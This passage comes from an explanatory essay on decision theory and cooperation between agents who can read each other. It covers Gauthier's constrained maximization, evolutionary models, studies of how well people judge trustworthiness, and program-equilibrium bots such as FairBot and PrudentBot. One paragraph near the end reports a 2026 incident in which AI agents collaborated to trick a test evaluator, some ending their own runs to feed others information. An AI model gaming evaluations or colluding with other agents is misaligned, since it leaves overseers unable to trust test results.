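If *u*′ is 1/3 and *u*″ is 2/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. So *p* must be more than three times *q* in an evenly divided population, and more than 11 times *q* if only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer. Suppose constrained maximizers recognise each other 60% of the time. For constraint to be worthwhile, straightforward maximizers must exploit them in fewer than 20% of their meetings in the evenly divided population, and in fewer than about 5% in the other. If *p* is less than twice *q*, constraint isn't worthwhile however common it is.

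Gauthier had earlier made the simpler argument that a constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward maximizer because she has some chance of making and keeping an agreement, while a straightforward maximizer has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that some chance isn't enough, because she also has to make up for her losses when others exploit her.

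### Exploitation by mistake

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, amends Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation. Gauthier's formula omits the case in which one constrained maximizer recognizes another as trustworthy and cooperates, while the other mistakes the first for a cheat and betrays it.

The acceptance rates from the single-judge test can cover this case. Suppose each player reads the other independently, and trusts a constrained maximizer with probability *a* and a straightforward maximizer with probability *f*. Suppose also that cooperating always costs a player *c* and gives the other player *B*. Constraint then pays when

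*a*(*B* − *c*) > *fB* + *fc*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

This condition is the hitchhiker test plus a term for what a constrained maximizer loses by cooperating with cheats. That term is close to zero when nearly everyone is trustworthy. In Gauthier's example *c* is 1/3 and *B* is 2/3, so the condition becomes *a*/*f* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. His thresholds of 3 and 11 therefore stay the same, but they now apply to the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which an experimenter can measure by asking people whom they would trust.

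### When everyone else is choosing too

The formula treats *r* as a fact about the population that the agent can know before deciding what sort of person to be. Franssen objects that this makes everyone else a simple rule-follower, so Gauthier's argument covers only a single rational agent who joins a population of people who aren't choosing anything. Franssen argues that when two rational agents confront each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

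Suppose *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.15, with the payoffs as before. If the other player is a constrained maximizer, an agent can expect about 0.58 from being one too and about 0.43 from being a straightforward maximizer. If the other player is a straightforward maximizer, she can expect about 0.28 from constraint and 0.33 from straightforward maximization. Each player therefore does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this structure a *stag hunt*, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a hunter should go after the stag if he is confident that his partner will, and otherwise after the hare if he is confident that his partner won't. Here, an agent should choose constraint if she thinks the other player is more than 25% likely to choose it. That makes trustworthiness a reasonable gamble, but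 Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would choose it, and two people who are each confident that the other won't would both be right to refuse.

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, raises the related possibility that an agent thinks other people's dispositions depend on her own. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds it inconsistent to treat others as responsive when the agent chooses an act but as fixed when she chooses a disposition. Gauthier said that he spoke of choosing a disposition only to show which disposition is best to have. Mintoff doubts that this helps, since someone who asks which is best must still decide whether to treat other people's dispositions as fixed.

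Mintoff also finds a gap that remains even if people are completely transparent. Suppose each of two players will cooperate if and only if she expects the other to. Both can see this, but they still may not cooperate, because each may be waiting for a reason to expect the other to. Redefining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested that players look for a different property, such as readiness to return cooperation when moving second. A player can have that property without first forming an expectation about anyone else. The hitchhiker moves second, so this readiness is what the driver needs to look for, and the problem of mutual waiting doesn't arise.

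According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, players who move at the same time must be able to detect each other's disposition, and how well each can do so must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. A player who detects dispositions well but doubts that her partner does has reason to expect betrayal, because her partner may not see that she is trustworthy.

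### Emotions that are hard to fake

Gauthier's model works only if people can read each other's character, but it doesn't explain why they can. The economist Robert Frank offered an explanation in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who feels guilty when she cheats has a reason to keep faith even if nobody could punish her. Feelings also show in the face, voice and posture, which people control poorly. If others can see that she is prone to guilt, they can choose her as a partner, and she gains more from these partnerships than she loses by not cheating.

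Frank illustrated this with a game in which two trustworthy partners get $4 each and two cheats get $2 each. When a cheat is paired with a trustworthy person, the cheat gets $6 and his partner gets nothing. If nobody can tell the types apart, a cheat earns $2 more on average whatever the mix of types, so trustworthy people die out. If everybody can tell them apart at a glance, trustworthy people pair with each other and cheats die out.

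Trustworthy people and cheats coexist if inspection is accurate but costs $1. A trustworthy person who inspects finds a good partner and ends with $3. If she doesn't inspect and a share *h* of the population is trustworthy, she expects $4 × *h*, so she should inspect when *h* is below 75%. Above that level, cheats are too rare to be worth looking for, so people stop inspecting. Cheats then prosper, which brings *h* down again. The population settles at about three trustworthy people to one cheat.

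Other models let players choose how much to find out. Capraro and Halpern contrast their translucent players, who get information free, with Solan and Yariv's "games with espionage", in which one player can buy noisy information about what the other plans to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries could be more transparent than individual people, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

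Easy mimicry damages Frank's proposal more than costly inspection does, because it removes the difference the inspector is looking for. If a cheat can fake guilt convincingly, *f* rises towards *a*, and once they are equal no sacrifice is worthwhile. The incentive to fake is also largest where trust is most valuable. A dishonest hitchhiker who could raise her chance of a lift from 1% to 99% would gain $980,000 on average, and could profitably spend almost that much on acting lessons. Frank's proposal therefore needs signals that people can't produce at will, since a signal that is only expensive to fake will fail when the stakes are high enough.

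Evolution could favour either the judge or the liar. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) mentions the hypothesis that human intelligence evolved largely through a contest between detecting lies and concealing them. If so, as judges improved, selection would have favoured more skilful liars, and the judges would not necessarily have stayed ahead.

### Preferences that evolve

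Economists have studied Frank's idea with models in which preferences evolve, a method Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Each agent acts on her preferences, but her number of descendants depends on her material payoffs, such as food or money. A hitchhiker who hates breaking promises may be happier when she pays, but only the ride and the $1,000 affect how many descendants she has.

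Such a hitchhiker can still leave more descendants than a selfish one. If drivers can see what she wants, they pick her up, and she ends with *B* − *c* while the selfish one gets nothing. Otherwise they treat both alike, and she ends with *c* less every time. A preference that leads its owner to make sacrifices can therefore spread only through its effect on how others treat her.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When players can observe each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it is efficient, so universal betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma can't last. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which nobody could gain by changing only her own act. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means universal betrayal. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, these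 conclusions mostly hold when preferences are nearly always visible or nearly always hidden. An important exception is that some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are hidden become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of observing preferences.

This result favors trustworthy people, but it depends on how the model defines partial visibility. A player either sees the other's preferences correctly or sees nothing. Nobody mistakes a cheat for a trustworthy person, so an agent who cooperates only with those she has positively identified can't be exploited. In Gauthier's notation, *q* is zero, and his condition holds however small *p* is. People who read faces make mistakes in both directions, and Gauthier's thresholds show how quickly mistaken trust erases the gains from cooperation. A judge who is usually unsure but never fooled makes trustworthiness more advantageous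 than one who always has an opinion and is often wrong.

### A simulated population

Topper ran a similar contest between decision theories. In each generation, the program paired 10,000 agents at random for 100 rounds of a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who cooperated got 7 each, and two who betrayed each other got 4 each. If only one betrayed, he got 10 and the other got 1. Agents who scored well were more likely to reproduce, those who scored badly were more likely to die, and a few changed type at random.

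The population began with equal numbers of three types. Cooperators always cooperated. Defectors always betrayed, as CDT recommends in this game, so Topper treats them as CDT agents. FDT agents chose according to a signal of the other player's type, which was right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent, reasoning that a partner with the same signal would decide as she did. When it indicated either of the other types, she betrayed, because their choices didn't depend on hers. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 points a game, CDT agents 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1. FDT agents then took over the population.

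Topper's payoffs are evenly spaced, like Gauthier's 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the two models can be compared directly. At 90% accuracy, a Defector passes for an FDT agent 5% of the time, so *a*/*f* is 18. At 60% accuracy, a Defector passes 20% of the time and the ratio falls to 3, which is Gauthier's threshold for an evenly divided population. Topper found that FDT agents never cooperated at 60% accuracy or below, and so did no better than CDT agents. They came to dominate from about 65%.

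FDT agents were at a disadvantage when they were rare, as Gauthier's formula predicts. When CDT agents started with a nine-to-one majority, FDT agents still won, but only because mutation kept adding to their numbers. When Topper turned mutation off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

In a second simulation, each agent faced a predictor with two transparent boxes instead of another player. The boxes could hold 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT agents spread so fast that after 200 generations the starting population made no difference, even if it had consisted entirely of CDT agents. They did not need to be common to succeed, because an agent's reward from the predictor does not depend on how many others are like her, and no other player can cheat her. When Topper drew the prizes at random and the accuracy from between 50% and 100%, FDT agents quickly dominated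 three of the first six runs. The lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%.

Topper hoped the simulations would settle a question that philosophers' arguments had not. They do show that agents who keep faith can spread when others read them moderately well, but they exclude the most dangerous competitor, a type that sends the FDT signal and then betrays. Every agent's signal depends on its true type. If mutation could produce such a mimic, it would exploit FDT agents for 10 points at a time until their signal was useless. The winners' reasoning also mattered less than their conduct, since an agent with no decision theory who cooperated with anyone giving the right signal would have earned the same points. A causalist can accept the result, as she could accept the results of Greene's experiments.

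### Caring about other people

If evolution favoured agents who keep faith, it need not have given them a new decision theory. Schwarz argues that changing what agents want, his remedy for blackmail, would have worked as well. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish causalist confesses. But if she cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to keep the total down. If the clone stays silent, her own silence makes the total two years instead of ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. Silence is then never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it.

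Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causalist who cares what happens to others. He credits the idea to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

General kindness would not quite be enough to make the hitchhiker prefer to pay. If she cares about the driver's money exactly as much as her own, she is indifferent between keeping the $1,000 and handing it over. She needs a more specific motive, such as the guilt Frank describes or the preference for keeping faith that MacIntosh recommends.

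An agent with these preferences depends on a discerning judge just as much as an FDT agent does, but the two act differently when the judge is bad. An FDT agent pays only if she thinks the driver can distinguish payers from cheats well enough. An agent with a conscience pays either way. She loses money with undiscerning drivers, but she may be easier to read, because the driver only has to notice that she has a conscience. To predict the FDT agent, he would also have to know how good a judge she thinks he is.

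People behave more like the agent with a conscience. In Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe's 1995 trust game, the two players sat in separate rooms and never learned who the other was. Many second players still sent money back, although they had nothing further to gain. Topper suggests that norms such as honour may be built into how people make choices, rather than being things they want. Selfish FDT agents would have no reason to honour trust from someone who couldn't see them or otherwise predict their choice, so the experiment fits Schwarz's account better.

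Schwarz therefore has a strong case about what probably motivates trustworthy people. He also doesn't have to suppose that a function returned a different answer. But his proposal, like MacIntosh's, doesn't settle what someone should do if she lacks these preferences. Sobel also warns about acquiring them for their benefits. He thinks a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on its object, whatever the rewards for having it. A person could rationally want wealth, he says, even if she were sure that only people who didn't want it would get any. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker's love of money isn't irrational just because it leaves her in the desert.

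### How well people read each other

All these models depend on how far *a* exceeds *f* for real judges. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each then played one prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, choosing privately, and predicted their choices.

The participants made 198 predictions and were right about 76% of the time. Always predicting cooperation would have been almost as accurate, since the other player cooperated in 73.7% of cases. But the participants' suspicions were informative, because 57% of the people they expected to betray them did, more than twice the overall rate of 26%.

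These figures imply that the participants expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and 60% of those who betrayed. If they had trusted people accordingly, *a*/*f* would have been about 1.5. That is too low for constraint to be worthwhile with Gauthier's payoffs and 74% of the population trustworthy, which would require a ratio of nearly 2.4. Constraint would be worthwhile in a game where cooperators gave up less than about 27% of what the other player gained. In a one-sided encounter like the hitchhiker's, the limit would be about 33%.

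Later studies agree that people can predict each other's choices a little better than chance. In *We Can See Inside*, Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay (2016) ran three new studies in which people met face to face, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They confirmed the finding by pooling their results with those of all the earlier replications they knew of.

Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied a television game show in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012). Contestants talked to each other and then played a prisoner's dilemma for prize money. Experimental subjects watched them and estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate. On average, their estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who betrayed. If a judge trusted 57% of the first group and 50% of the second, the ratio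 of those rates would be 1.14.

Faces alone seem to reveal even less. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) showed people photographs of strangers who had played a trust game. In one study, 131 students decided whom to trust, and in another, 266 predicted who would prove trustworthy, with money at stake in both. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the strangers had behaved.

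Lie detection is closer to the driver's task. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 judges, who had no special equipment or training. The judges believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, and were right 54% of the time overall, far below the driver's 99%.

The table applies these rates to a hitchhiker. The last column gives the largest share of the benefit she could pay and still do better, on average, than someone who would refuse to pay.

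| What the judge goes on | Trusts those who keep faith (*a*) | Trusts those who betray (*f*) | *a*/*f* | Largest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to half an hour's conversation (Frank, Gilovich and Regan) | 89% | 60% | 1.49 | 33% of the benefit |
| A statement that may be a lie (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 53% | 1.15 | 13% of the benefit |
| A photograph (Jaeger and colleagues) | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | about 1 | none |

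The driver asks for only 0.1% of what the ride is worth, so honesty pays even if the driver is just an ordinary judge of lies. An honest hitchhiker could expect 0.61 × $999,000, or about $609,000, and a dishonest one 0.53 × $1,000,000, or $530,000. Gauthier's players need much more accurate judgments, because each loses half as much by cooperating as they gain when the other cooperates. They would need a ratio of at least 2 even if almost everyone were a constrained maximizer, and none of the measured ratios is that high.

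The experiments on cooperation may also overstate how much a person gains by changing her disposition, because they compare different people, whereas *a* and *f* describe how a judge would treat the *same* person under either disposition. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven found that their subjects correctly expected women to cooperate more often than men. That pattern helps a judge predict who will cooperate, but it doesn't make the judge more likely to trust a man who resolves to keep faith. The subjects also correctly expected more cooperation from contestants who volunteered a promise. That signal is easier to change, but a cheat can also volunteer a promise.

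Many of the lie-detection studies avoid this problem, because the experimenter tells people whether to lie or tell the truth. The difference between 61% and 53% is therefore better evidence of how a change of intention affects a person's appearance. But the difference is small, and the lies were often about things that didn't matter to the liar. Someone begging for her life in a desert might give away more, or might act more convincingly.

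## What changes when the judge can read or run the agent's program?

The judges in those experiments had only faces and conversation to go on. If the agent is a computer program and the judge has its source code, he can try to work out what it will do, or run it and watch. In the ideal case he trusts every program that would keep faith (*a* = 1) and no program that would betray him (*f* = 0), so a program does better by keeping faith whenever it gives up less by doing so than the benefit is worth. Prediction is harder when two programs judge each other, because each one's act then depends on a prediction of the other's, and the predictions can be circular.

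### Handing in a program

In a *program game*, each player hands in a program that reads the other program's source code and then makes its owner's move. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player could do better by handing in a different program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, its owner gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

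Betrayal is always the better move in the ordinary one-shot game, but a program that always betrays can be a worse choice than another program, because the opponent's program can read it and respond. A player's choice of program therefore causally affects her opponent's move. A causalist has as much reason as anyone to submit a program that others will cooperate with, just as she would welcome a chance to bind herself in the desert. Program games show which commitments would work if others could read them, but they don't settle whether CDT is right about unbound agents.

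Players who can read each other's programs may still not cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always betray are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by cooperating with a program that will betray regardless.

The idea of letting players read each other's programs grew out of an older argument about similar reasoners. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces that argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two fully rational players who know everything about their situation should reach the same decision. Since either both will cooperate or neither will, each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". In the 1980s Ken Binmore considered letting players exchange coded descriptions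 of their programs before the game, although he still thought cooperation irrational. Such an exchange lets players check whether they are alike instead of assuming it.

### Cooperating only with copies

The easiest check is to compare the two programs letter by letter. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 in the paper that introduced the term "program equilibrium". Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot. CliqueBot needs its own code for the comparison, but programmers have long known how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

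If both players hand in CliqueBot, each gets 3. CliqueBot betrays any other program, so a player who switches gets at most 1, and neither has a reason to switch. A copy given the same input must make the same move, so CliqueBot doesn't need to predict its opponent's behaviour.

The agreement fails if the two programs differ at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that betrays a copy of itself because the copy has an added comment, a note to human readers that has no effect when the program runs. Two programs that implement the same idea in different programming languages would also betray each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to work out for herself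 which ones belonged on it.

The coarse interviewer in the earlier example missed a candidate's one planned theft. CliqueBot makes the opposite mistake by rejecting every program whose code differs from its own. It never accepts a dishonest program, but it also rejects nearly every honest one.

### The reciprocal cooperator

A better judge would look at what the other program does. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed one in 1992, the *reciprocal cooperator*. It cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return for cooperation and betray in return for betrayal. Otherwise it betrays.

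Gauthier's constrained maximizer needs to know only that the other player will cooperate if it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it therefore differs from the reciprocal cooperator when the other player cooperates unconditionally. The constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 3, while the reciprocal cooperator betrays and gets 4.

The reciprocal cooperator keeps faith only with players whose own cooperation depends on it, so it defects against a player who cooperates with everyone. A self-interested agent who applied the test for keeping faith would do the same, though this seems harsh. A player who cooperates with everyone is like a driver who picks up every hitchhiker. For that driver, *a* and *f* are both 1, so a hitchhiker gains nothing from being honest.

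Such conditional rules are hard to turn into working programs. If one player copies the other and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both players copy, mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal both satisfy the rules, which don't determine which one occurs. Programs that try to compute each other's moves may loop forever. Nigel Howard (not the Howard behind the copy-matching program) prevented this by arranging the rules in levels, so that a rule could refer only to rules below it. But then the players have to settle who plays at which level.

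Danielson wrote approximations of both strategies that cooperate with their own copies, although according to the encyclopedia, his constrained maximizer can't be paired coherently with every program. Treating a strategy as a program also answers the doubt that transparent people might abandon their intentions once others had relied on them. A program's rule determines its move, so it can't reconsider later.

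### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless loop by using proofs. Their program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if there is one and betrays if not. The proof must start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it.

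When FairBot meets its own copy, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This result is much less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal both look consistent, and one might expect both searches for a proof to fail.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "*P* has a proof". The theorem concerns any system that contains Peano arithmetic:

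If the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If *P* has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true.
2. Anyone can verify this from FairBot's code, so the system proves □*P* → *P*.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

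Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft. The second step shows only what would follow if a proof existed. Löb's proof justifies the third step using a statement *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *P*". If *L* has a proof, the system can confirm that it does, and combining this with *L* yields a proof of *P*. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if *L* has a proof, so does *P*. It also proves □*P* → *P*, so it proves that if *L* has a proof, then *P*. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *L* has a proof, and *P* follows.

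The two programs can differ. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From their code, the system proves □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would give a proof of each part, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), and Löb's theorem yields both statements. FairBot can therefore cooperate with a version of itself in another programming language, and even with many versions that use different axioms.

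FairBot's success depends on requiring a proof to cooperate rather than to betray. Another program could cooperate by default and betray only if it proved that its opponent would betray it. If *P* is the statement that this program betrays its copy, the same four steps show that both copies betray. Both programs match the act they predict from their opponent, but two copies of FairBot get 3 each, while two copies of the other program get 1 each.

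For a pair of FairBots to be an equilibrium, they must cooperate with each other and, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out, neither player can stand to gain by submitting a different program. The first condition follows from Löb's theorem. The second holds because FairBot betrays any program that betrays it, which leaves that program's owner with 1 instead of 3.

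No computer can search through every possible proof, but Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate when they check only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified results about such limited programs in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

### What FairBot does not have to imagine

FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent and acts on what it finds. Unlike FDT, it doesn't have to suppose something impossible, that a fixed procedure gives a different answer from the one it actually gives.

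A related program comes closer to evaluating its own options. It cooperates if it can prove that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. If the axioms are consistent, there is no proof that this program will betray. Such a proof would also prove the "if" statement, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The program would then cooperate, perhaps with an opponent that betrays it, and this would contradict the proof. Oesterheld reports that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who introduced the program, showed that it cooperates with its own copy.

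These programs achieve the cooperation between similar reasoners that FDT is meant to produce, but they are much narrower than a decision theory. Neither program weighs probabilities or compares payoffs, and a programmer has to decide in advance how the program will respond to each kind of proof.

### Telling FairBot from a pushover

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 3 where betrayal would earn 4, and Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. To readers who think FairBot is only being decent, they reply with the example of a woman with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could "choose" to mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator,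 but nobody thinks she should go out and spread the virus in return for its not mutating.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it and a proof that the opponent would betray DefectBot, a program that betrays everyone. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but betrays CooperateBot. The second proof requires the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot betrays DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, but an inconsistent system would contain a proof of every statement, including the statement that DefectBot will cooperate.

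Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot needs something like its test involving DefectBot. A program that examines only how others would treat it can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot if it can be proved to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot's cooperation is then just as provable as CooperateBot's. It will therefore cooperate with both. A judge has to see how an agent would treat a cheat to find out whether the agent's trust depends on others' good conduct.

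PrudentBot is a slightly awkward judge for defenders of FDT. It seems unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because its treatment of an opponent depends partly on what that opponent would do in a different game, against DefectBot. This check has a reasonable purpose, which is to find evidence of how the opponent responds to betrayal. Other programs run similar checks for no good reason. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot.

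Judges like TrollBot make it impossible to write a program that does best against every opponent. For any program a player submits, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such opponents to arise naturally, but they haven't found a satisfactory way to exclude them. They are also cautious about applying their theorems to real agents, because their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. People's ability to read each other only remotely resembles this exchange of code. They claim to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

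### Running the other program

In practice, a judge may be unable to prove anything useful about a program that is hard to interpret. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network. The judge could run the program instead, but if two programs each start by running the other, neither finishes.

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Oesterheld solves this with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

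Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.1. The first has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it runs the second, which has the same 10% chance and otherwise runs the first again. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates at once. The program that ran it copies the move, as does each program above that, so the original program cooperates too. Each chain takes ten runs on average, and only about one in 200 goes beyond 50. Both players therefore get 3, just as two FairBots would.

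An opponent that always betrays can exploit the program. With ε at 0.1, the program cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten and gets 0.9 on average, while DefectBot's owner gets 1.3. In general, someone who always betrays this program expects 4ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε. She could get 3 by cooperating, so she gains nothing by betraying as long as ε is at most 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives. Reducing ε to 0.01 makes exploitation rarer but lengthens the average chain to 100 runs.

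The table shows what each program earns for its owner against four opponents. A rewritten copy behaves identically but has different code.

| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Like the original FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it would score higher by defecting. He was still discussing how to avoid this in an AXRP podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

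Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. A one-shot game has no previous move, so the program copies what the opponent does in the simulation. The same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single encounter. Players who meet only once can therefore get some of the cooperation that repeated play makes possible.

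The method is harder to extend to three players, because each program may have to simulate two others. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, each starts an average of 1.8, so the tenth generation would contain more than 350 simulations on average. The simulations are certain to stop only if ε is at least one half, which would make the programs easy to exploit.

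A program that searches for proofs about its opponent can cooperate with one that simulates its opponent. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the ε-grounded program will too, because that program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, FairBot then finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that programs of these two kinds cooperate in every pairing, including with PrudentBot if PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

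### Seeing only part of a program

All these programs can read their opponent's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs with less information. In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities for what its opponent might be, much as Gauthier's translucent people form uncertain impressions of each other. If the probabilities always identify the opponent, the game is the same as the original program game. If they are the same for every opponent, the program gets no information about which one it faces, and its owner might as well choose a move directly.

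In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. This agrees with Gauthier's formula and Topper's simulations, in which cooperation needed sufficiently accurate judges. These results don't show that more information helps in every game.

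Duclaux and colleagues were partly prompted by reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents worked together to trick the evaluator in a test. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which appears irrational for each agent considered alone. The agents may have cooperated because they could predict one another, but agents with a shared goal would behave the same way without predicting anything, just as Schwarz's causalist stays silent because she cares about her clone. The incident shows that such agents sometimes make sacrifices for each other, but not which decision theory, if any, describes them.

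### A judge who has to pay to look

Reading a program takes work, so a judge may choose not to do it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the judge that choice. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI keeps faith, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split equally. If it betrays her, the company takes all $150,000 and she loses her savings. If she walks away, neither side gains anything.

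Without more information, Alice walks away, because the company would do better by betraying her. Suppose she can pay $7,000 to have a programmer run the AI in a closed test environment and see what it will do. If she always paid, the company would always make the AI keep faith. But then she would be wasting $7,000 each time, so she would be tempted to trust the AI without testing it, which would tempt the company to betray her.

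In equilibrium, Alice and the company each randomize so that the other is indifferent between its options. If the company keeps faith, it gets $25,000 whether or not Alice runs the test. If it betrays her, it gets $150,000 when she trusts it blindly and nothing when she tests. The company is therefore indifferent when she trusts it blindly one time in six and tests it the other five. Alice is indifferent when the chance of betrayal is 7%, because testing then saves her an average of 7% × $100,000 = $7,000, which is what the test costs.

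On average, Alice gains 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, or $16,250, and the company gains $25,000. Both do better than if she had walked away. There is still an equilibrium in which the company usually betrays and Alice walks away without testing.

One might expect Alice to test more often if testing were cheaper, but the table shows that she doesn't.

| Price of the test | Alice tests | The company betrays | Alice's average gain | The company's average gain |
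|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 times in 6 | 1% of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 times in 6 | 7% of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5 times in 6 | 15% of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice has to test at a rate that keeps the company indifferent between keeping faith and betraying her, and that rate doesn't depend on the test's price because the company doesn't pay for it. The price instead affects how often the company can betray her before testing becomes clearly worthwhile. If the test costs more than $20,000, Alice would lose money on average, and this form of cooperation is no longer possible.

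The earlier test for keeping faith applies exactly to the company. The benefit *B* is $150,000, and the cost of keeping faith, *c*, is $125,000. An AI that would keep faith is always trusted, so *a* is 1, and one that would betray is trusted one time in six, so *f* is 1/6. Then *a*(*B* − *c*) and *fB* both equal $25,000. A judge who pays for her own predictions buys them just often enough that betrayal earns the company no more than keeping faith.

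Kovařík and colleagues regard Parfit's hitchhiker as a variant of this game, except that philosophers usually treat the driver's behaviour as fixed. If the driver responded to incentives as Alice does, he could leave most passengers unchecked. A dishonest hitchhiker gains only $1,000 by not paying for a ride worth $1,000,000 to her, so accurately checking one passenger in a thousand would remove her advantage.

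### When prediction makes things worse

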